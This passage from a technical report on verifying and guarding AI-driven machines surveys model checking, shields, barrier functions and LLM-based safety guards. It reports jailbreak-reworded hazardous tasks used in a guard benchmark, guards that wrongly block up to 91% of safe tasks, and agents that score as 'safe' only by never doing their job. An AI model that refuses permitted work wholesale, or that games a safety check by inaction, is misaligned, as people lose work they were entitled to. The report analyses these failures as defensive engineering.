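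The policy in the insulin trial, with about 4,500 parameters and four inputs, is well within the size that verification tools can handle. A tool could try to prove, for instance, that the policy never proposes more than 0.05 units per minute when glucose is below 110, whatever the trend or the time of day. But such a proof would not show how the patient's glucose changes afterward.

### Proofs about the network and the physics together

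To cover what happens next, a tool has to follow the whole loop. It starts with a set of possible states, such as all positions within a metre of the path. It computes every action the network could choose from those states and every state those actions could lead to, then repeats this from the new set. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, the machine is safe for the period covered.

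The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow at each step. Suppose the drone has drifted x metres, and at each step its controller subtracts a correction u = x/2. If the drift starts between −1 and 1 metre, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 metres after one step. Interval bounds treat x and u as unrelated, so they include impossible cases such as x = 1 with u = −0.5, and the computed range is −1.5 to 1.5 metres. After ten steps, the true drift is at most a millimetre, but the computed limit is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 metres.

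Better tools use shapes that record how the action depends on the state, which removes most, but not all, of this error. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four such tools on 12 benchmarks. In one, a car whose cruise control is a small network (five layers of 20 neurons) follows another car that suddenly slows down. The task is to prove that the gap stays above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel. The cars' starting speeds can vary by only 0.2 metres per second. The proof has to cover five seconds, or 50 decisions by the network, whereas a ten-minute taxi ride would involve 6,000 decisions at the same rate.

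Other benchmarks in the set last up to 20 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues write that very large networks remain a challenge even in isolation, and that reasoning about networks inside physical systems is a key problem. One of the four tools can't represent a controller that acts only every tenth of a second, so it analyses a slightly different car, one whose controller acts continuously.

Some proofs avoid the growing error by covering only one step. The engineer looks for a set of safe states that the machine can't leave in one step, and so can never leave. For the drone, the set could be every drift of at most 1 metre. When x is between 0 and 1, u is between 0 and 0.5, so even crude interval bounds put the next drift between −0.5 and 1. By symmetry, a drift between −1 and 0 leads to one between −1 and 0.5. A drift that starts within 1 metre therefore stays within 1 metre forever, not just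 for ten steps.

The "safety certificates" in the competition table work this way. They cover control tasks with two to six state variables, and the networks to be checked already include the equations of motion. Of the 12 certificates, six held and six had counterexamples. The hard part is finding a suitable set, which a trained network does in these tasks.

Both approaches rely on correct equations of motion, including details such as a car's tyre grip. The engineer can let the grip vary from 0.4 to 0.8 in the model, but then the reachable sets grow faster and the proof may fail even if the car is safe.

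### Computing the probability of an accident

Some machines can't avoid every accident, because the wind or the patient's body is partly random. Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a bad event is. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, applied it to language models that choose every action themselves. Their method has five steps:

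1. An engineer writes down the surroundings as a list of states, with the actions available in each state and the probability of every possible next state.
2. A program turns the current state into a prompt.
3. The language model answers, and a parser converts the answer into an action. If the answer is invalid, the parser uses a default action or reports an error.
4. The program adds only the states to which that action can lead, then repeats the process for each new state until no more appear.
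5. Storm, a model checker, computes the exact probability of reaching a dangerous state.

Step 4 saves a lot of work because the program never queries the language model about situations the agent can't reach. The method also doesn't depend on the language model's size or inner workings, since it uses only its answers.

One of the tasks was Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 squares numbered 0 to 15. The agent starts on square 0 in one corner and has to reach square 15 in the opposite corner without falling through holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the chosen direction a third of the time and to each side a third of the time. If the edge of the grid blocks a move, the agent stays where it is.

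Storm solves one equation for each reachable state. Square 6, for example, has a hole on its left and another on its right. If the agent answers UP there, its probability f of eventually falling in is:

f(6) = ⅓ × f(2) + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 1

The table shows results for five language models and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The last column follows from the others, since an agent that falls in can't reach the goal.

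| Agent | Reachable states | Probability of falling in | Highest possible probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 17 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 17 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned policy | 14 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The learned policy does about as well as any agent could. Solving the equations for the best choice on every square gives a maximum probability of 14/17, or about 0.82, of reaching the goal. The language models were small and are now old, and Gross and colleagues did not try to find good prompts, so their results demonstrate the method but don't show what current models can do.

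### Safe because it never arrived

Mistral's agent has no chance of falling into a hole, the best safety result in the table, but it also can't reach the goal. The goal is at least six moves from the start, so any route to it passes through at least seven squares, and the agent could reach only four. Under the rules of the game, an agent is limited to four squares with no hole among them only if it answers UP every time. It starts in the top row, so it can't move up, and the ice carries it left and right along that row forever.

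Storm's result is correct, but the requirement it checked was incomplete because it covered only whether the agent would fall in. A more complete requirement is that the agent reaches the goal without falling in first, with a probability of at least, say, 0.8. The learned policy meets this requirement, while Mistral's agent scores zero and comes last.

The taxi task in the same experiments has a similar gap. The property was that the taxi never runs out of fuel. The prompt gave the language models the taxi's position, its fuel level and the location of the filling station, but didn't mention a passenger. Gemma 3 4B got a perfect score, which is possible without ever picking up a passenger.

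A safety-critical machine can cause harm by doing nothing. An insulin pump that never delivers insulin satisfies any rule against overdoses, but the patient still becomes seriously ill. Every proof that something bad never happens therefore needs a second proof that the machine does its job or reaches a state where stopping is harmless.

A proven property can also be useful in one setting but not in another. The insulin controller's fusion rule takes a weighted average, so simple algebra proves that the combined dose never exceeds the larger of the two proposals, which is useful to know for a pump. The same theorem holds for the car that averages two steering commands, but it doesn't help there, because each command is safe on its own and their average steers the car into the obstacle between them.

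### What goes wrong with a large language model

The methods above run into several problems when a hybrid agent includes a large general-purpose language model.

Language models are too large for most proofs about the network itself. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to certify that small changes to the input would not change the next token predicted by GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. For one very small size of input change, the method certified 54% of 50 samples with a safety multiplier of 1.5, and 40% with a multiplier of 2, the setting at which the researchers found no wrong certificates. These certificates are weaker than strict proofs because the researchers had to tune the multiplier. Each certificate also covers only one token, and a plan may contain hundreds.

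Treating the model as a black box, as Gross and colleagues do, avoids this problem but requires querying it for every reachable state. DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours to cover the 17 states of Frozen Lake, and it had not finished a stock-trading task after five hours. A household robot with a camera has far too many possible images to list.

Giving the agent memory can greatly increase the number of states. In Frozen Lake, the prompt contains only the current square. If it also contained the full history, the language model could answer differently on two visits to the same square, so the program would have to treat each history as a separate state. A move has up to three outcomes, so 20 moves can produce up to 3²⁰ histories, or about 3.5 billion.

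Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed to make the same prompt always get the same answer, so their results hold only for that seed. A model checker could include the randomness if it had the language model's probabilities for each answer, as researchers have already done for learned policies. But Ollama, the software Gross and colleagues used to run the language models, didn't provide those probabilities.

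A hosted model can change without the developer's knowledge, and a proof about the old version's answers doesn't cover the new version. A developer who wants to rely on such a proof needs a copy of the model that nobody else can update.

The main problem is that nobody has a formal definition of "understood the scene". A proof needs a precisely defined set of inputs, and no one can specify the set of images in which a police officer is telling a car to stop. One substitute researchers have tried is the set of images that a network can generate. In the competition, a network turns a distance and four other numbers into a road image, so a tool can check every image the network can generate for a range of distances. The proof doesn't cover any other images.

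The other substitute is for wording. In a benchmark called safeNLP, a language model turns sentences and their paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space. The verification tool then draws a box around the points and checks that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model. A new paraphrase could also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

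A narrow adviser is much easier to verify. The one in the insulin trial has only three inputs: 361 glucose values from 40 to 400, 31 carbohydrate values and 24 hours. That makes about 270,000 possible prompts, so a developer could record every answer in about three days at one per second. The pump could then use the table of answers instead of the model, which would remove the random sampling and the risk that an update changes the answers. Other proofs could then treat the adviser as a fixed function.

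For a planner with open-ended inputs, the more promising approach is to assume nothing about the language model. A model checker can treat the planner as an opponent and compute the worst outcome over every sequence of choices. If a robot has ten skills, a proof that no sequence of them can bring the arm near a person holds for any planner, regardless of what it remembers or how often its provider changes it. Similarly, a tool could check that a small driving policy brakes for a nearby object whatever hint the language model gives it.

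The drawback is that most agents fail such a strict test. In Frozen Lake, the worst case is at least 0.98, because DeepSeek-R1 reached that value without any attempt to produce the worst case. To pass, an agent usually needs something that blocks the most dangerous choices, such as a shield, which the next section covers.

### Combining proofs with tests

If nobody can prove the whole agent safe, a developer can still prove some parts safe and test the others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this. The developer writes a contract for each component, specifying what the component guarantees and under what conditions. The evidence for a contract can be a formal proof, a set of simulated tests, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool then works out what the contracts imply about the whole system.

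If one contract holds in at least a share p₁ of runs and another in at least p₂, both hold in at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For example, if the sensors meet their contract in at least 98% of runs and the brakes meet theirs in at least 99%, both do so in at least 97%. The rule is cautious because it allows for the worst case, in which the two parts never fail in the same run.

Vin and colleagues tried the tool on a simulated emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed when there is no rain or snow. The third sensor stands for a learned camera system and has no guarantee. The braking system uses the median, or middle, of the three readings. If the true distance is 40 metres and the sensors report 40.5, 39.6 and 12, the median is 39.6. Whenever two readings are accurate, the median is too, however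 wrong the third is. The camera system could therefore be any black box, including a vision-language model.

This argument covers the 35% of scenes in which both guarantees apply, so the tool simulates only the other 65%. After eight hours, it showed that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenes, compared with 91.55% for ordinary testing, both with 99.8% confidence. Vin and colleagues add that 15 minutes with the tool gave a better result than eight hours without it.

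That speed-up is larger than skipping scenes should produce. Skipping 35% of them allows only about one and a half times as many to be covered in the same time, so 15 minutes with skipping can't achieve more than eight hours without it if both methods see the same share of failures. This may be because the simulated sensors sometimes violate their guarantees. Ordinary testing would count the resulting failures, while the proof assumes they can't happen.

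In the second case study, a simulated drone has to fly along a wall in the wind. The proofs cover 53% of scenes, which leaves time for about 2.1 times as many scenes. After eight hours, the limit on the failure rate fell from 0.39% to 0.19%, close to the factor one would predict. The requirement also avoids Mistral's problem, because the drone must stay clear of the wall and the floor but approach them when it is too far away.

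Proofs are becoming faster to write. The researchers spent a long time writing those for the braking system by hand, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. The AI-written proofs are no less trustworthy, because the proof checker Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. ScenicProver also generates the statements to be proved directly from the contracts, so the AI can't replace them with easier ones.

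The results are still modest. With a limit of 94.59%, the braking system could still fail in one scene in 18. Both studies assume that real sensors meet their specifications, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. For a hybrid agent, the method's main benefit may be easier maintenance. When the developer changes the language model, the proofs about the brakes and the median remain valid, so the developer only has to gather the evidence that depends on the model again.

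### Trying to break what the model checker approved

A model checker can approve an unsafe agent if the model it checks leaves something out. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, search for failures that would reveal such gaps. They tested learned policies that did not include language models on two navigation tasks and on insulin dosing.

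The program builds a small graph by grouping recorded states and estimating the probability of moving from one group to another. Storm then checks whether the policy reaches its goal without passing through an unsafe group. If Storm finds no violation, the program starts new simulated runs from the riskiest states and steers them towards situations that are rare in the recordings.

The model checker Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. With a budget of 100 runs, the guided search found 94 in one navigation task, Maze, and 86 in the other, Navigation2. After the researchers added a shield, Storm found no violations in either task, so a developer who relied on it alone would have approved both agents. The guided search still found 63 violations in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

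The graph's poor fit to the policy helps to explain this. The graph gave the same action as the policy in about 83% of its groups of states in Navigation2, 51% in Maze and 37% in insulin dosing. Storm's results for insulin dosing therefore apply mostly to the graph rather than to the policy that would be used.

Some of the 94 violations the search found could be false alarms. The program counts a violation when a learned risk estimate passes a threshold, whether or not anything bad then happens. It also alters states directly to make them riskier, and some of the altered states may be impossible to reach. Replaying each violation from a normal start would show which are real.

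Le and colleagues also prove that their method misses a violation with at most a small, stated probability. But the proof assumes that the graph either contains each unsafe path or marks that path's starting point as high-risk, that the risk estimate is accurate everywhere, and that the program detects unfamiliar situations. These assumptions are hard to check, and a developer who could confirm them all would already know most of what the method is meant to find.

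The approach is still useful without that guarantee. After any successful proof, a developer can spend a fixed amount of simulation time trying to produce the failure that the proof rules out. If a replayed run fails, the model behind the proof is wrong, and the developer has to correct it and run the proof again.

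## Can a separate guard make an unproved agent safe?

A runtime guard checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. If the guard works, the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the policy or the language model, because their bad proposals never reach the machine. This argument has four premises:

- The guard observes everything that determines whether an action is safe.
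- The guard's model of what happens next is correct.
- At least one safe action is always available.
- The guard acts in time.

If all four hold, the agent can't cause any harm that the guard's rules describe, but it can still cause harm that no rule covers.

### Shields

A shield is a guard that a program computes from a safety rule and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The program first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are unmarked. It can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it.

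Frozen Lake, the slippery grid from the model-checking experiments, shows how strict this can be. Square 6 has a hole on each side, so every move from it could end in a hole, and the program marks it. The program also marks square 10, because every move from there could lead to square 6 or another hole. It then marks squares 9, 8 and 4 for similar reasons. Apart from the goal, only the top row stays unmarked, and the shield allows only UP there. Every agent would then behave like Mistral's, which avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

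The usual remedy is to accept a small risk. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the risk of harm over a set number of steps stays below a limit, assuming, perhaps wrongly, that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the limit is 10% over four steps, and at each step the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk. The shield allows the risky action every time, because safe actions could follow. An agent that always takes it has a 34% chance of harm (1 − 0.9⁴), more than three times the limit. Developers should therefore measure the risk of the shielded agent over a whole task.

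Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee depends on its model. A shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle. If a hybrid agent's guard and planner get their descriptions of the scene from the same vision-language model, both can miss the same hazard.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A simplex arrangement has a capable but unproved controller, a simple trusted one, and a decision module that switches between them. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to work by Sha in 2001 and notes its later use in flight control and spacecraft. The trusted controller does not have to be good at the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives emergency braking, hovering and driving at restricted speed as examples of what it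 might do.

The module must switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still prevent harm. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) calls the states where this is possible the recoverable region. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 8 metres per second and its trusted controller can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. The drone needs 8 metres to stop. If the module checks every half second, the drone can travel another 4 metres before the switch, so the module must act at least 12 metres from the wall. If each check waits three seconds for a language model's answer, that distance grows to 32 metres.

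Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect a problem only if the system exposes the relevant information. They also warn that a switching threshold estimated from tests is not a formal guarantee.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, uses a similar design. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, writes that it pairs an AI driving system with a parallel "classical safety stack". A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows guardrails that pass on either the AI system's plan or a conventional system's fallback plan. That fallback includes perception, prediction and planning, so it is much harder to prove correct than a controller that only brakes. Kani cites the car's top Euro NCAP rating, but the rating also covers crash protection and doesn't show how well the fallback works.

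### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function suits machines whose state varies continuously. The engineer writes a function h of the machine's state that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. The guard allows an action only if:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Here α is a positive number that limits how quickly the machine can approach the boundary. Far from the boundary, h can fall quickly, but it cannot fall at all when it is zero. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, a property that *Enhancing Safety in Nonlinear Systems* (2024) calls forward invariance.

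Suppose a car must stop at least 2 metres before a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second (6 m/s²). If d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed, the engineer can use:

h = d − 2 − v²/12

The last term is the braking distance. With acceleration a, the rate of change of h is −v − v × a/6, so the inequality becomes:

a ≤ 6 × (α × h/v − 1)

For a car travelling at 12 metres per second, with α = 0.5, the limits are:

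| Distance to obstacle (metres) | h (metres) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | +3.0 |
| 30 | 16 | −2.0 |
| 20 | 6 | −4.5 |
| 14 | 0 | −6.0 |

If the policy proposes to speed up at 30 metres, the guard replaces the proposal with −2.0, the closest action it allows. The guard does not change a proposal to brake harder than that. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies the method to adaptive cruise control.

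In this example, the car always has a safe action available, because the guard never requires braking harder than 6 m/s² while h is zero or more. This works because h includes the braking distance. A guard that used only the distance to the obstacle could let the car get too close to stop in time.

The guarantee fails if the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². The guard still counts the car as safe 14 metres from the obstacle, but the car needs 18 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. The engineer can prevent this by using the wet-road figure in h. The guard then starts to slow the car at 44 metres instead of 38, even when the road is dry. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) studies this kind of error for a car that follows another on a road of uncertain slope.

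The guard can also fail because of delay. At 20 metres, a car that holds its speed for half a second uses up all 6 metres of its margin.

### Finding where a shield is needed

Checking every action can take a lot of computing. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduced the amount of computing by using verification to find where a policy is already safe. They picked the five best of more than 250 policies trained to steer around obstacles. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but for each one, verification found inputs that would make it act unsafely.

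A full shield prevented all collisions and changed only 5% to 11% of actions, but it multiplied computing time by 31 to 40. The researchers then divided the possible inputs into small regions, proved the policy safe in some of them, and ran the shield only in the rest. The shield was then active 29% to 45% of the time, which cut computing time to 13 to 22 times that of the policy alone. In a second task, they skipped the formal proof to save time, so the evidence that those regions are safe is only statistical.

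A successor, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), extends the idea to robots with large models. In its system, FEARL, a large model interprets the camera images and the instruction, and a small network chooses the final action. The small network has two layers of 32 units. It receives a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 from the large model, along with simple safety readings such as laser distances. A verification tool checks the small network for every list the large model could send, so the result doesn't depend on whether the large model understood the scene.

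The tool certified 79% to 99% of the small network's possible inputs, and a shield covered the rest. The certificate is statistical and allows up to 0.5% of the certified inputs to be unsafe. In simulation, the shielded robots had no safety violations, compared with rates of up to 2.7% without the shield. In 18 runs on a physical robot, the shielded version had no collisions, while the collision rate without the shield was 27.8%. Both versions succeeded 61.1% of the time.

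FEARL can check only rules about its safety sensors. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass placed near the edge of a table, which a laser distance reading doesn't reveal. Similarly, a guard against collisions would keep the robot that carried a lit candle past towels from touching them, but might still let the flame get close enough to set them alight.

### When the guard is also AI

An onboard layer in Waymo's cars checks every proposed trajectory. Waymo describes it as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that applies physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

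Using AI here makes sense because judging whether a path risks a collision requires predicting what other people will do. But a learned guard can make wrong predictions, so it needs its own validation. Waymo's post gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes, how many dangerous trajectories it misses or how often it stops the car needlessly. The layer and the driving model could also both overlook the same pedestrian if they rely on the same perception, and the post doesn't say whether they do.

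### Guards for language model planners

Household hazards are hard to capture in hand-written rules. *HomeGuard* (2026) argues that homes contain too many objects and possible interactions for engineers to list, and that descriptions of the scene are often unreliable. Researchers have therefore built guards that also use language models.

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard for planners that act step by step. Before each action, a vision-language model examines the scene, retrieves similar past cases and writes a short check that a program can run. For "turn on the microwave", the check might be that there is no fork inside. The guard also keeps a record of recent steps, so it can make the robot turn off a stove left on earlier.

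In simulation, the RoboSafe guard reduced the average share of hazardous instructions that robots carried out from 84.11% to 4.78%. Success on safe tasks fell by 7.22 percentage points, to 89.00%. An older guard, ThinkSafe, cut hazardous executions to 7.56%, but success on safe tasks dropped to 24.11%. RoboSafe did less well on long tasks in which the danger depends on the order or timing of steps, raising the share of safe plans from 10.00% to only 36.67%. The physical tests covered only two tasks with a robot arm.

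An independent comparison found a much higher cost. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guards with the same planner, GPT-4o, in a household simulator. They used 300 safe tasks, and 300 hazardous ones reworded to get past safety measures. One of the guards comes from *EMBGuard* (2026), which acknowledges that it can miss hazards outside the camera's view, such as a lit stove. These are the results for four of the guards, with Llama Guard and EMBGuard checking the text of the plan:

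| Guard | Hazardous tasks carried out (%) | Safe tasks wrongly stopped (%) | Safe tasks completed (%) | Guard's computing time per safe task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 0 | 64.8 | 0 |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 35.6 | 3.4 | 63.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 21.2 | 21.7 | 53.0 | under 1 |
| EMBGuard | 19.6 | 31.1 | 45.8 | under 1 |
| RoboSafe | 5.8 | 91.0 | 11.3 | 22.8 |

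RoboSafe again let through the fewest hazards, but it wrongly stopped 91% of safe tasks. The results may differ from the original ones because Wang and colleagues had the planner write low-level action sequences directly, while the original agents replanned using feedback. Differences in how each team set up the guard could also explain the gap. Either way, developers can't assume that a guard will perform as well with their own agent as it did in its creators' tests.

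The speed results also conflict. *RoboSafe* reports 0.15 seconds to check and carry out an action, compared with 0.13 seconds without the guard. The two teams probably measured different things, because a short check runs almost instantly, but a language model can take seconds to write it.

Giving Llama Guard and EMBGuard the camera image as well as text made them miss more hazards. When Llama Guard checked plans, the share of hazardous instructions it let through rose from 44.4% to 66.1%, while needless stops fell from 21.7% to 11.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mostly harmless contents of the image make the guard more likely to approve.

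Even a small loss on safe tasks matters when hazards are rare. Suppose 10 in 10,000 household instructions are hazardous. On *RoboSafe*'s figures, the guard would prevent about 8 hazardous executions and cause about 720 safe tasks to fail, or 90 failed tasks for each hazard prevented. That may be worthwhile if the hazard is a fire, but users may switch off a guard that makes so many safe tasks fail.

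### Harm that arrives after the action

A guard that reacts only to the current state can intervene too late when actions have delayed effects, as SafeInsulinGuard did in the earlier overdose example.

The guard has to limit the dose in advance. In that example, active insulin was already taking glucose from 180 to 120 mg/dL, and each unit lowered it by 30. The patient could therefore receive only (120 − 70)/30, or about 1.7, more units without going below 70, but the controller delivered 2.25. A guard with this limit would have prevented the overdose, but only if it had the right figure for how much each unit lowers the patient's glucose. If the true figure is 35, the active insulin also lowers glucose more than expected, and the dose the guard allows takes it to about 52.

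Kwon and colleagues built a guard that forecasts glucose for several candidate doses and adapts its forecasts to each patient. They tested it with eight training methods, and it improved time in range by 13% to 14% for the strongest ones. But the guard only makes doses with dangerous forecasts less likely to be chosen, so it can't guarantee that the patient never receives one.

The guard also stops checking forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in the readings made it over-react in that range, for example by repeatedly recommending sugar. It leaves decisions to the policy there until glucose drops below 60, when it blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates. This avoids needless corrections, but it removes the forecast check just as glucose approaches and crosses the clinical limit of 70. A tester should start many simulated patients in this range and check what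 the policy does without the guard's help.

### What intervention does to the agent

Each time a guard changes an action, it can put the agent in a situation that was rare or absent in training. FEARL provides some evidence that this can hurt performance. When the agent's large component was a vision-language-action model, the guard changed only 1.13% of actions, but task success fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. Episodes can last up to 500 steps, so the guard made at most about six changes per episode on average. The robot may have had trouble recovering from unfamiliar positions, or it may have kept repeating the blocked action until time ran out, but the paper doesn't establish which.

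The guard and the agent can also work against each other. If a car's guard brakes and its policy immediately speeds up again, the car may switch rapidly between braking and accelerating at the edge of the safe set, which engineers call chattering. A simplex arrangement can reduce chattering by returning control to the agent only once the machine is well inside the safe set.

Training the agent with its guard can help it learn to work within the guard's limits. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the guard carried out, so that the agent doesn't get credit for a blocked one. However, an agent that has always had a guard may never learn to avoid the hazard itself, and could be more dangerous than one trained without a guard if the guard fails.

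Some guards relax their rules when the agent gets stuck. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses a language model to write new rules for a planner after reviewing its past runs. If the rules leave no possible action, the system goes back to a minimal hand-written set. It also deletes a rule that the planner has tried to break too many times. Deleting a rule this way makes sense if it forbids crafting a second pickaxe in Minecraft, one of the test environments, but it would be dangerous for a safety rule, because an agent that kept trying to break the rule would eventually be allowed to.

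### Testing the guard and the agent

Developers should first test the guard without the agent. A simple program can propose the most dangerous actions available in each state, so the result doesn't depend on how often the real agent would choose them. Developers should then violate each assumption the guard relies on by hiding an object from the sensors, changing the road's grip, starting close to the edge of the safe set, and delaying the guard's response. For a small guard with fixed rules, a proof can replace some of these tests.

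The agent also needs tests in which the guard records its decisions but doesn't enforce them. These show how much the agent relies on the guard and how much harm a guard failure could cause. Finally, the agent and guard should run together in closed-loop tests. In some of these, the tester should force an intervention at a random moment to see whether the agent recovers.

| Figure to report | How to calculate it |
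|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Share of actions the guard changes, and share of tasks with at least one change |
| Missed hazards | Share of dangerous proposals the guard lets through |
| Needless stops | Share of safe proposals the guard blocks, and share of safe tasks it stops |
| Remaining harm | Harm per task with the guard on, compared with the guard off |
| Lost performance | Difference in task success with the guard on and off |
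| Response time | Typical and longest time per decision on the machine's own computer |

The intervention rate is hard to interpret without the next two figures. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. One guard blocks 990 of the dangerous actions and no safe ones. Another blocks 90 dangerous actions and 900 safe ones. Both have an intervention rate of 0.99%, but the first misses 1% of the dangerous actions and the second misses 91%.

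Response time is also easy to misread. Wang and colleagues found that tasks took 0.96 times as long with one version of EMBGuard as with no guard. Tasks that the guard blocks end early, so a guard that stops many tasks can look fast. Timing each decision separately avoids this problem.

A single overall score can hide the most important failures. In the same comparison, a version of Llama Guard that checks only the instruction had the best average over five measures, but 20.1% of hazardous tasks still ended in harm. A developer should set a separate limit for each measure before testing. The developer also needs to repeat the combined tests after changing the language model, because the new model may respond differently when the guard blocks it.

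## How many tests are enough?

A hybrid agent and its guard may complete 200 test runs without a failure because they almost never fail, but a system that fails once in 100 runs on average would also have a 13% chance of this result. The number of runs a developer needs depends on how low a failure rate they want to claim and on whether each run adds new evidence.

### The basic formula

If an agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough runs that an agent with a rate of exactly p would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

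(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Claiming a failure rate below one in 1,000 runs requires 2,995 runs without a failure, and claiming a rate below one in a million requires 2,995,731.

The test's 95% chance of catching a bad agent applies only to a single attempt. If a developer tests 20 versions, each exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Developers should therefore report every attempt, including failures they later fixed.

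The test also rejects many good agents. An agent with half the permitted failure rate has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3/p runs, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate still has a 26% chance. A developer can plan for this by allowing one failure, which raises the number of runs to about 4.7/p, or two, which raises it to about 6.3/p, but has to choose before the first run.

### Rates too low to test

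Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Testing for injuries takes much less driving, about 3.9 million miles by the same formula, because reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles.

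Two 1993 papers, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Butler and Finelli and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Littlewood and Strigini, concluded that testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that aviation requires. Showing that a system has no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need 342 years to complete them.

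Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a system that has run for t hours without failing has only a one-half chance of surviving another t hours, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start. Under that assumption, the chance of surviving t hours is proportional to 1/t, so the chance of surviving another t is 1/(2t) ÷ (1/t) = 1/2.

Multiplying two components' failure rates to estimate how often the combined system fails is valid only if the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that confirming independence by testing takes about as many runs as testing the combined system directly.

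### Two hundred runs or ten patients?

Two hundred independent runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. But suppose the runs are twenty simulated days for each of ten patients, as in the insulin trial by Lops and colleagues. If the controller's safety depends largely on the patient's body, a second day with the same patient adds little information, and the 200 runs are closer to ten independent tests. Ten randomly chosen patients without a failure show only that the share of patients at risk is below about 26%, because if 26% were at risk, there would still be a 5% chance of choosing none of them (0.74¹⁰).

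Most trials fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a correction for the effective number of runs:

effective runs = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per patient, and ρ measures how similar one patient's runs are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With 200 runs, 20 per patient and ρ = 0.1, there are about 69 effective runs and the bound is roughly 4%. With ρ = 0.5, there are 19 effective runs and the bound is roughly 15%. If a trial has no failures, the tester can't estimate ρ from them and has to use something that does vary, such as each patient's lowest glucose, or assume the worst case.

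The remedy is to spread the same 200 runs over 200 patients. Similarly, a robot's runs can be spread over more kitchens, and a car's over more junctions.

### Scenarios and repeats

A language model that samples its answers adds variation within each scenario, so the tester must divide a fixed budget between new scenarios and repeats of old ones. For an estimate of the overall failure rate from k scenarios with m repeats each, the squared standard error is:

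B/k + W/(k × m)

B measures how much the failure rate differs between scenarios, and W measures the average randomness within one. More repeats shrink only the second term. The best number of repeats is:

m = √[(W/B) × (cost of a new scenario / cost of a run)]

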